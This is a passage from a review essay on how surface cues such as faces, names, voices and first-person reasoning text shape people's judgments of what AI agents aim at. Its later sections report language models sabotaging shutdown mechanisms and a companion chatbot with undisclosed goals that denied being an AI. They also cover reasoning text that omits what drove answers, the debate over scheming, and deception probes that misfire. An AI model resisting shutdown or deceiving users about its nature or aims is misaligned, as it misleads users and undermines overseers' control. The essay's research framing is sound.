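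The cues may still have depended on each other. When the chatbot kept its machinelike style, giving it a photograph and a human name made almost no difference to how humanlike it seemed (its rating was 0.08 points lower on the seven-point scale). With the photograph and name in place, switching to a humanlike style raised the rating by 0.65 points, more than twice the average effect of style. Perhaps a face and a name help only when the chatbot's writing style matches them. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, though, so it needs repeating.

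A larger meta-analysis, *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that cues work in combination. Across 165 studies with 54,917 participants, it found several combinations of appearance, name, female gender and practical abilities that shaped whether customers felt they were dealing with someone. The effect of adding a name may therefore depend on the machine's other features.

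*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested two bundles of cues on 2,400 people in six countries, who chatted freely with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. One bundle gave the chatbot a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and replies of varying speed and length. The other made it warmer and more empathetic, and had it ask follow-up questions.

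The two bundles together raised the humanlikeness rating by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The published test statistic implies a d of about 0.32, almost the same as for the bundle on the investment chatbot. Both effects are about half of Roesler and colleagues' average for several cues on a robot. A chatbot has no body or movements for designers to make more humanlike, which may explain some of the gap.

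### Trust and perceived humanlikeness

The bundles did not consistently increase trust, whether it was measured by questionnaires or by the Trust Game, an economic experiment in which a player decides how much money to give a partner who may not return it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that the same design choice could raise self-reported trust in one country, such as Brazil, and lower it in another, such as Japan.

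Meta-analyses also find cultural differences, but the pattern isn't consistent. *Bridging the trust gap* found a stronger link between anthropomorphism and trust in AI chatbots in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. 范 and colleagues found that Eastern consumers responded better to humanlike behaviour, while humanlike looks brought more positive attitudes in the West. The Japanese result shows that a category as broad as "Eastern" can hide a lot of variation.

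Part of the disagreement about trust comes from mixing the measured effects of cues with correlations between people's ratings. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, people who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. By the formula above, these convert to effects of about 0.85 and 1.5. But the cues themselves did not significantly raise trust, so the correlations may mostly reflect differences among the raters, as in the car studies.

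*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) found a moderate correlation between humanlike features and trust across 62 studies with 18,878 participants. Movement, personality and voice were each moderately correlated with trust. A meta-analysis that includes correlational results will find a much stronger link than one limited to experimental comparisons, so these results do not show that adding a voice to a machine would make people trust it moderately more.

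### Cues that help with the task

Roesler and colleagues also asked whether a humanlike feature was relevant to the task. An example from TU Berlin is an eye movement that shows what a robot is currently processing. Eyes that never move would be irrelevant because they don't show this.

Relevance affected how people behaved with robots but not how they rated the robots. This fits the later experiments in which a robot arm's informative eyes made people faster but did not make the arm seem more mindful.

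The finding comes from comparing different studies, so it can't prove that relevance caused the difference. Researchers who design a task-relevant cue probably also measure speed or accuracy on a task where the cue can help. A single experiment could test the effect of relevance by giving the same robot either eyes that point to its next target or eyes that move at random, then comparing both performance and ratings.

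### What the averages leave out

The average effect in Roesler and colleagues' meta-analysis is a poor guide to what a particular cue will do on a particular robot, because results varied a lot between studies. The I² was 88%, which means that about 88% of the variation among the observed effects reflected real differences between studies and the rest was chance. If every study had compared two groups and had the average of 77 participants, this would roughly imply that true effects spread around the mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.6, and that humanlike design would have a negative effect in about one case in five.

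Roesler and colleagues excluded studies on the uncanny valley, the ones most likely to find that humanlike design puts people off. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) partly filled this gap in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, which combined 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies. People liked robots more the more humanlike the robots seemed, up to about three quarters of the way along the scale, where liking levelled off but did not fall. Hardly any study had used a robot that people found very humanlike, so the data could not show whether there is a valley beyond that point.

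Perceived humanlikeness explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people liked the robots. Moving robots seemed more humanlike than still ones but were no more likeable, while robots that talked or made sounds were more likeable but no more humanlike. The result for movement is somewhat uncertain because only 19 evaluations were of still robots and the coders often disagreed about whether a robot had moved.

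In marketing research, 徐, 段 and 姚 (2022) combined 274 effects in *拟人化总是有效的吗?* ("Is anthropomorphism always effective?") and found that humanlike design in AI services produced both positive and negative emotions. They attribute the negative emotions to the uncanny valley.

Publication bias can also inflate the average effect, because small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished and the small studies that do appear tend to report larger effects than the big ones. Roesler and colleagues tested for this imbalance and found one in the opposite direction, as if studies with large positive effects were missing. Taken at face value, this would mean their average is too low.

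Researchers seem to have little reason to hide impressive results. More likely, small and large studies differed in other ways. For example, small studies may have used industrial robots more often, and humanlike features tend to have smaller effects on how people see those robots. When results vary this much, such differences can easily look like missing studies in a test for publication bias. The test therefore gives little reason either to raise the average or to assume that publication bias is absent.

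### Robots on a screen and in the room

The meta-analyses disagree about whether cues have larger effects when a robot is physically present. Xu and colleagues found larger effects on trust, though not on social presence, when the robot was in the room. Having a body made no significant difference in their analysis, which treated a robot on video as having a body but not being present. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that humanlike features were more strongly linked with trust when the agent was not a physical robot, and when people interacted with it remotely.

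Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a live robot gives people many other things to judge it by, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' result. The opposite is also plausible, because a gaze or a gesture may be more striking from a robot a metre away than from one on a screen.

Neither meta-analysis can settle this, because studies with live robots differ from online ones in their cues, tasks and participants. Xu and colleagues also estimated the influence of seven characteristics at once from 44 effects, or from 35 when they left out the results they had counted as zero. Presence and embodiment overlap heavily, so their separate estimates are unreliable. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to meet the same robot on a screen or in the room, with or without a particular cue.

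### The main experiments compared

The table below lists the main experiments on single machines. Effect sizes are approximate, and a plus sign means ratings rose but no comparable effect size is available.

| Experiment | Cue | Was behaviour identical? | What it measured | Effect (d) | Did it measure purpose directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice on a car | Driving yes, but the voice announced events | Mind; overall trust | 0.65; 0.48 | No |
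| Schroeder and Epley | Voice instead of text | Yes, same script | Whether a person wrote it | 0.63 | No |
| Schroeder and Epley | Lively instead of flat reading | Yes, same script | Whether a person wrote it | 0.33 | No |
| Hietanen and colleagues | Eyes on pictured robots | Yes, none shown | Agency and experience | + | No |
| Broadbent and colleagues | Humanlike face instead of blank screen | Yes, apart from moving lips | Humanlikeness; trustworthiness | 1.36; −0.20 | No |
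| Schreiter and colleagues | Mock driver on a forklift | Forklift yes, but the driver's head followed people | Trust | 0.7 (p = .051) | No |
| Kawabe and colleagues | Eyes facing the direction of travel | Yes | Animacy, including intentions | + | Whether it had intentions, not which |
| Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch | Eyes instead of arrows | Yes, same arm movements | Speed of choosing the arm's target | 0.45 | Only where the arm was heading |
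| Wallkötter and colleagues | Description suggesting a richer mind | Yes | Mind, online; in person | 0.76; 0.24 (not significant) | No |
| Thellman and colleagues | Humanoid robot instead of a person | Yes, same scenes | Intentionality; conscious goal | Almost none on average intentionality | Whether it had a goal, not which |
| Cohn and colleagues | Voice reading answers aloud | Yes, same answers | Humanlikeness; accuracy | 0.17; 0.1 | No |
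| Reani and colleagues | Name; photograph; style | Name and photograph yes, style no | Humanlikeness | 0.005; 0.13; 0.18 | No |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth | No | Humanlikeness | About 1 | No |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Two bundles, including name, tone and warmth | No | Humanlikeness | 0.32 | No |

The three experiments with more than a thousand participants found effects below 0.4, while many of the smaller ones found effects above 0.6. Chance probably explains part of this. With 33 people in each group, as in the Iris experiment, the difference between two groups must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a small experiment tends to attract attention only when its estimate happens to be large. But all three large experiments tested chatbots online, so the kind of machine may also explain some of the difference.

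The size of an effect also depends on the experiment's design. The two largest effects in the table, for a humanlike face and for warmth, come from experiments in which each person could compare several versions. Someone who buys a robot with a face usually can't compare it with the same robot without one.

No experiment in the table asked people to say in their own words what the machine was trying to do. An earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues came closer, by asking 1,100 people in ten countries an open question about what, if anything, had made a chatbot feel human or not human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22.5% how fast it replied, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned anything to do with intentions. People may still have had opinions about the chatbot's aims that they didn't mention, since the question was about humanness. The conversations were also about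 subjects such as favourite foods, and a chatbot that recommended a particular brand might have given people more reason to think about its aims.

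## Judging what an AI agent is aiming at

Most people in these experiments had no particular reason to wonder what the machine was aiming at. Users of Day, a companion chatbot, had more reason because it had undisclosed goals for every conversation. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) asked 22 adults to chat with Day over several weeks, then interviewed them and showed them the goals.

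Two language models ran Day. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile of the user, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to the user and goals for the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's messages with these notes in its instructions. One user drank coffee every day despite disliking it, and called it a "liquid responsibility". Day's goals for her included exploring what this ritual meant.

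Day also followed one of two strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, it kept asking about the same subject even when the user tried to change it. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it changed the subject often and was instructed to "get bored". The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants encountered both. Under either strategy, Day chatted like a friend, remembered earlier conversations and presented itself as human. Participants had been told in the consent form that they would be talking to an AI that mimics human behaviour, but when one of them asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

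In the interviews, 11 people said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. It did have one, but some of the participants' explanations of its behaviour were less accurate. One man thought Day was trying to impress him and really cared about him, whereas its published goals are about understanding the user. Some participants attributed a change of strategy to Day having an off day.

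Seeing the goals changed how all 22 people thought about their conversations. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Another was unconcerned, and pointed out that people can use a vacuum cleaner without thinking about how it works. Twelve wanted some control over Day, such as a way to tell it not to dig so deep when they were tired. Half the group reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One person had believed that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but the horizontal strategy never went deeper with anyone.

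Even so, 16 people credited Day with adapting to them, and participants kept saying that it had "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". These descriptions may have been accurate. Day did adapt to some extent, because Gemini rewrote the notes on each user before every session, and the vertical instructions did make it seek depth.

The study can't show that Day's persona caused any of the errors, because nobody talked to a version with the same goals but without the friendly manner and the claim to be human. People most often said they sensed an agenda because Day constantly asked questions, which is a behavior and not a surface cue. The interviews were also about who controlled the conversation, which probably led people to talk about agendas more than they otherwise would have.

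Yun and colleagues had a written record of the goals the machine was instructed to pursue, which most experiments on surface cues lack. Researchers could give some people Day and others a plain chatbot with the same goals, ask everyone what the system was trying to do, and compare the answers with the record. The published results do not include this comparison.

### Three ways a cue could mislead

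A face, a voice or a persona could distort judgments about an AI agent's aims in three ways. People may see an aim where there is none. When a machine does have an aim, they may assume it is a familiar human one. Or they may trust the machine so much that they stop checking what it does.

Kawabe and colleagues' randomly moving cube is the best evidence that a cue can suggest an aim where there is none. Freire and colleagues describe an evolutionary explanation for such errors, proposed by Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so natural selection may have favoured people who detected too many agents rather than too few. This would explain why people tend to see agents that aren't there, but it doesn't predict whether eyes, a voice or a name will have the largest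 effect.

Freire and colleagues also discuss the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with more understanding and empathy than its simple mechanism justified. The effect mostly concerns understanding, and people can feel understood by a program without thinking it wants anything. The Day study has little bearing on cases where people imagine a machine's aims, because Day had real aims.

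The "off day" and the children's idea that a robot wanted to rest in its box both explain a machine's behavior in familiar human terms. Another participant in the Day study heard that Day was "bored" when she mentioned a trauma. She took this as a sign of resilience, although Day was only following an instruction in the horizontal strategy to get bored. The researchers did not compare the machine with a less humanlike version in any of these cases, so the cases show that people use familiar explanations but not that a surface cue makes them do so more.

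AI researchers can make the same kind of mistake. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which some language models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when their instructions said to allow it. The experimenters interpreted this as self-preservation, an aim familiar to people. A later investigation found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish a task calls for different precautions from one that resists in order to survive, because the first might accept a shutdown once the work was done.

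More experiments have looked at whether cues make people check less, with mixed results. The voice in Cohn and colleagues' study did not reduce people's intention to verify answers, and people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT were no more willing to take its advice. The clearest change in checking came in Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's robot arm study, but people checked less only while the eyes were reliable, which was reasonable.

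In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain the mixed results by arguing that seeing a mind in a system makes it possible to consider handing it a decision, but that people do so because the system seems to know more than they do. Nearly everyone accepts that other people have minds, yet few would ask a random stranger to calculate a drug dose. This is an argument, not an experiment, but it fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's competence affected trust far more than its warmth did.

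*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) cites earlier research in which even a greeting that signalled competence made users rely on an AI more. In the paper's own experiment, an assistant's style did not change how much mind users attributed to it, but the users were simulated, so this is weak evidence about people. If Lack and colleagues are right, a cue that suggests expertise should reduce users' checking more than one that suggests feelings. An impersonal medical chatbot could then carry a greater risk of going unchecked than a chatty companion.

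### Plain interfaces that hide an aim

People can also make the opposite error and miss real goal-directed behaviour because a system looks like a simple tool. Suppose a travel site has a search box with no name or personality, and the agent behind it has instructions to favour hotels that pay a commission. Its users may be less likely than Day's users were to suspect an agenda, although the agent has one that could cost them money.

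*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) shows how little an interface can reveal. The study examined the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four AI companions and four assistants. Both kinds of system could keep long-term memories, wake on a timer while the user was away and decide whether to send a message. Companions more often stored guesses about the user and the relationship, and treated the relationship as a reason to get in touch. Assistants used the same mechanisms to keep track of tasks.

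Some systems enforce limits on such an agent in code, while others only include them in the model's instructions. The user never sees this difference, but it can also affect whether a limit holds. Two agents could therefore sound alike in conversation and differ greatly in what they will do overnight. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it and did not test whether users underestimate plain assistants, so how common this error is remains unknown.

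Ten people who had built or modified their own companions were also interviewed. They knew about the timers and instructions, and had often set them up themselves, but still felt that their agents made choices of their own. Many said that they had set the timer, but the model decided what to do when it went off.

That is a fairly accurate description of how the software works. It suggests that technical knowledge can change which part of a system people see as purposeful without removing the impression of purpose. Whether competing knowledge weakens anthropomorphism, as the three-factor theory predicts, may depend on what the knowledge is about. But the researchers had looked for people in sustained relationships with an AI, and nine of the ten described their agents as romantic partners, so the interviews are a poor guide to how most programmers see their software.

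Trying hard not to anthropomorphize can cause the same error. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how fear of anthropomorphism led twentieth-century scientists to avoid explaining animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions. Later research found complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, uses the term "mimicry trap" for a related habit, in which people admit that a machine or an animal has done something that would normally count as evidence of intelligence, then dismiss it as imitation.

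Both arguments are about intelligence, but they also apply to aims. Someone who dismisses an agent's behaviour as "just predicting text" still needs to know whether it will book the more expensive hotel. The balance of harms in Barrett's example may also be reversed for a system that can spend money or send emails. Wrongly suspecting it of an agenda may waste a few minutes, but missing a real one could do lasting harm.

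### The coin at the end of the level

An agent's goal can be hard to identify even without surface cues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end instead.

During training, "wants the coin" and "wants the end" predict the same behaviour, so an observer with no other information should consider them equally likely. Watching a thousand more training levels wouldn't change that. The observer has to move the coin away from the end of the level to tell the two goals apart.

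Now suppose the agent appears as a cartoon character with a cheerful face. People know that game characters like coins, so the face might tilt an observer 3:1 towards "wants the coin". All the numbers in this example are invented, since no experiment has measured such a tilt.

Suppose also that an agent that wants the end would run past a moved coin in 90% of tests, while one that wants the coin would do so in only 20%, when it misjudges a jump. If the agent runs past the coin, the test favours "wants the end" by 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5:1. The observer multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

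odds after the test = odds before the test × 4.5

For the unbiased observer, the odds on "wants the end" rise from 1 to 4.5, a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%. For the biased observer, the odds rise from 1/3 to 1.5, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. The table shows what happens if the agent keeps running past the coin in further independent tests.

| Tests with the coin moved | Unbiased observer's belief in "wants the end" | Biased observer's belief in "wants the end" |
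|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 82% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% |

One good test outweighs the face, because 4.5 is larger than 3. After three tests, the two observers almost agree. A bias that affects only people's initial beliefs is therefore a minor problem if they run informative tests.

The bias does more damage if it also affects how the observer reads the results. Someone charmed by the cartoon might blame each missed coin on clumsiness, and treat it as favouring "wants the end" by only 1.5:1. After three tests, their odds would be 1.5³ / 3, or about 1.1, a probability of just 53%. Trust could have a still larger effect, because an observer who likes the character too much to test it stays 75% sure of the wrong goal, however many training levels they watch.

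Real tests are also less clear-cut than these. Moving the coin to the same spot three times would provide little more evidence than moving it once. An agent that is aiming for the coin but can't reach its new position will run past it, just like an agent that isn't aiming for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that, for agents in general, repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal.

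Researchers put a language model in a grid world, a simple map of squares, and told it to reach a goal square. It did well when they changed the map without making it harder, but harder maps and irrelevant objects that looked like goals both affected its behaviour. An observer who saw it move towards one of those objects could easily have misjudged what it was trying to reach.

The two goals in the coin example may not be the only possible explanations. An agent that just runs to the right would also pass the coin and reach the end, though it arguably has no destination. The observer would need a level that ends on the left to tell this agent from one that wants to reach the end.

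### Reasoning text in the first person

People who use a chatbot can seldom run such tests, but many chatbots now show a passage of reasoning, often in the first person, before they answer. If the passage includes "I aim to give the user reliable advice", the user seems to have learned the system's goal without having to infer it.

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's displayed reasoning affects people's impressions. They asked 234 US adults to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed some people a sentence or two of reasoning about its aim to be empathetic and validating, and showed others reasoning about providing expert, evidence-based guidance. The rest saw no reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the reasoning and the advice, but the prompt for the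 advice was the same for everyone, so the stated aims did not shape it.

| Rating (range) | Supportive reasoning | Expert reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no reasoning, the supportive text made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive (d ≈ 0.5) and warmer (d = 0.45). The expert text raised the score for understanding and trust (d = 0.4). Neither reliably changed how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to use it again.

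The comparisons with the group that saw no reasoning are flawed because the reasoning stayed on the screen for five seconds with a moving animation, and that group had no such display. Several people took the wait itself as a sign of effort. Comparing the two kinds of reasoning is fairer because both appeared for the same length of time. In that comparison, the supportive text still made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the expert text did (d of roughly 0.35, p = .047).

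Cox and colleagues ended with an open question about how participants felt about the chatbot's intention. They did not ask for ratings of its aims, and the questionnaire item "The chatbot understood my goals" is about the user's goals. Participants' comments on the open question show how convincing the text could be. One person who had seen the expert reasoning appreciated the chatbot's "thought process in formulating the answer, which did make its intentions clearer", although the text had played no part in formulating the answer.

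Some other participants felt let down when an elaborate statement of purpose led to a short, basic suggestion, and some found the supportive text patronizing or fake. People who saw no reasoning got advice from the same model and prompt, but they often described the chatbot as a machine, no better than a search engine. One complained that it "expressed no interest in me at all".

The experiment also can't show whether the first person mattered, since both kinds of reasoning used "I". A version that began "The system aims to" would test this. Cohn and colleagues made a similar comparison for ordinary answers and found that "I" had no overall effect, so the content of the reasoning may matter more than the pronoun.

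In commercial systems, the reasoning text usually has some connection with the answer. The model generates it first and then uses it as part of the input for the answer, which often improves the result, so the text could be an informative cue. But as Lack and colleagues point out, people may see only a summary by another model, or a label such as "planning" or "evaluating". Even the full text may leave out what produced the answer. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases.

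The emotional tone of the text is an even weaker guide to aims. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a very large reasoning model, describes mild swearing, remarks such as "brain fart" and self-praise such as "nailed it" in the model's reasoning on hard problems. Its researchers suspect the model picked these up from internet forums and other human writing in its training data. A user who read them might think the model badly wanted to solve the problem, when it may only have learned how people write while solving one.

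Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop calling such text "reasoning" or "thinking", because the words suggest that it resembles the steps a person would take. Lack and colleagues would also discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. But hiding the text from everyone would remove what is sometimes the clearest available sign that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. Safety researchers could keep reading it for such signs without treating it as a full account of the model's aims.

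### The dispute over intention words

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to describe models in terms of what they want, know or intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users don't share. The paper argues that many studies describe models as having intentions without enough evidence, though it doesn't dismiss the risk of scheming.

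Some researchers compare the study of AI agents' goals with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Terrace had hoped to show that Nim could use language, but he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

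One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples is the claim that language models "know" when someone is testing them. In the study behind it, models read transcripts and judged, better than chance, whether each came from a test. A model could do this without knowing whether it was being tested itself, just as an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

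They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The character's actions on stage are little evidence of what the actor wants or how the actor will behave at home.

Of the criticisms Summerfield and colleagues make, the one about cover stories is closest to the research on surface cues. A model that is told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, and sometimes does one and sometimes the other, sounds sinister. They ask readers to imagine instead a model that is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity, though the pattern of choices would be the same. A researcher could test how much the story influences judgments by showing people identical choices with each story and asking what the model wanted.

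Other researchers reply that the field needs words that imply intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that calling a model deceptive already attributes a mental state to it, because a system without beliefs can't really mislead anyone. The paper accepts that a language model's beliefs can be harder to work out than a person's or an animal's. But researchers who avoided all such words would struggle to describe the danger of deception, let alone look for it.

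The actor comparison can also support the use of these words, because users deal with the character, not the actor. If a model plays the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, and that assistant reliably pursues certain ends, describing its aims helps predict what it will do, whatever is true of the underlying model. How useful the description is depends on how stable the character is, and Summerfield and colleagues doubt its stability because a different prompt can bring out a different role.

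*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, gives a practical reason for describing agents as having intentions. It adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict it. A goal inferred from the first half of an agent's run is a useful description if it makes the second half much easier to predict. The researchers say that this usually holds in their experiments, but make no claim about what mental states, if any, the agents have. They also acknowledge that it is often hard to establish whether an agent did something intentionally.

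Gupta and colleagues take a middle position. They would keep words such as "deception" if each study defines them by something observable, such as a false statement that increases a model's reward when the model has access to the truth. They also distinguish three kinds of evidence. If a model disables its shutdown mechanism, behavioural evidence would show how often it does so, and functional evidence would show that this has a harmful effect, such as leaving its operators unable to stop it. Only causal evidence would support the claim that the model acts in order to survive. Researchers would get this evidence by changing the model's incentives or internal workings and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

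Waiting for causal evidence could be dangerous if a model is scheming. Gupta and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring a model or reporting an incident. People can take precautions against something without claiming to know why it happens.

Automated tools can also be misled by surface features. In tests, two probes, small programs trained to detect deception from a language model's internal activity, often classified text as deceptive when it was not. The text included sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, a character with a medieval peasant's beliefs, and a deceptive sentence that the model had merely translated. The probes had apparently learned to respond to features that often accompany deception, much as a person might distrust a robot because it looks sinister.

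None of these papers tested whether words that imply intention change what readers think a model wants. Inie and colleagues' experiment with product descriptions comes closest, but it measured trust, not what aims readers attributed to the products. Saying that a shopping assistant "knows" a customer's taste is also less alarming than saying that a model "schemes".

The coin example shows a weakness in the practical defence of intention words. In an ordinary level of the game, an observer who watches the first half of a run might conclude that the agent wants the coin, predict the second half perfectly, and still be wrong about the goal. Successful prediction supports one goal over another only where the two would lead to different behaviour. The test for the agent in the game is to move the coin, and for a model that resists being shut down, it could be to let the model finish its task and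 then try to shut it down.
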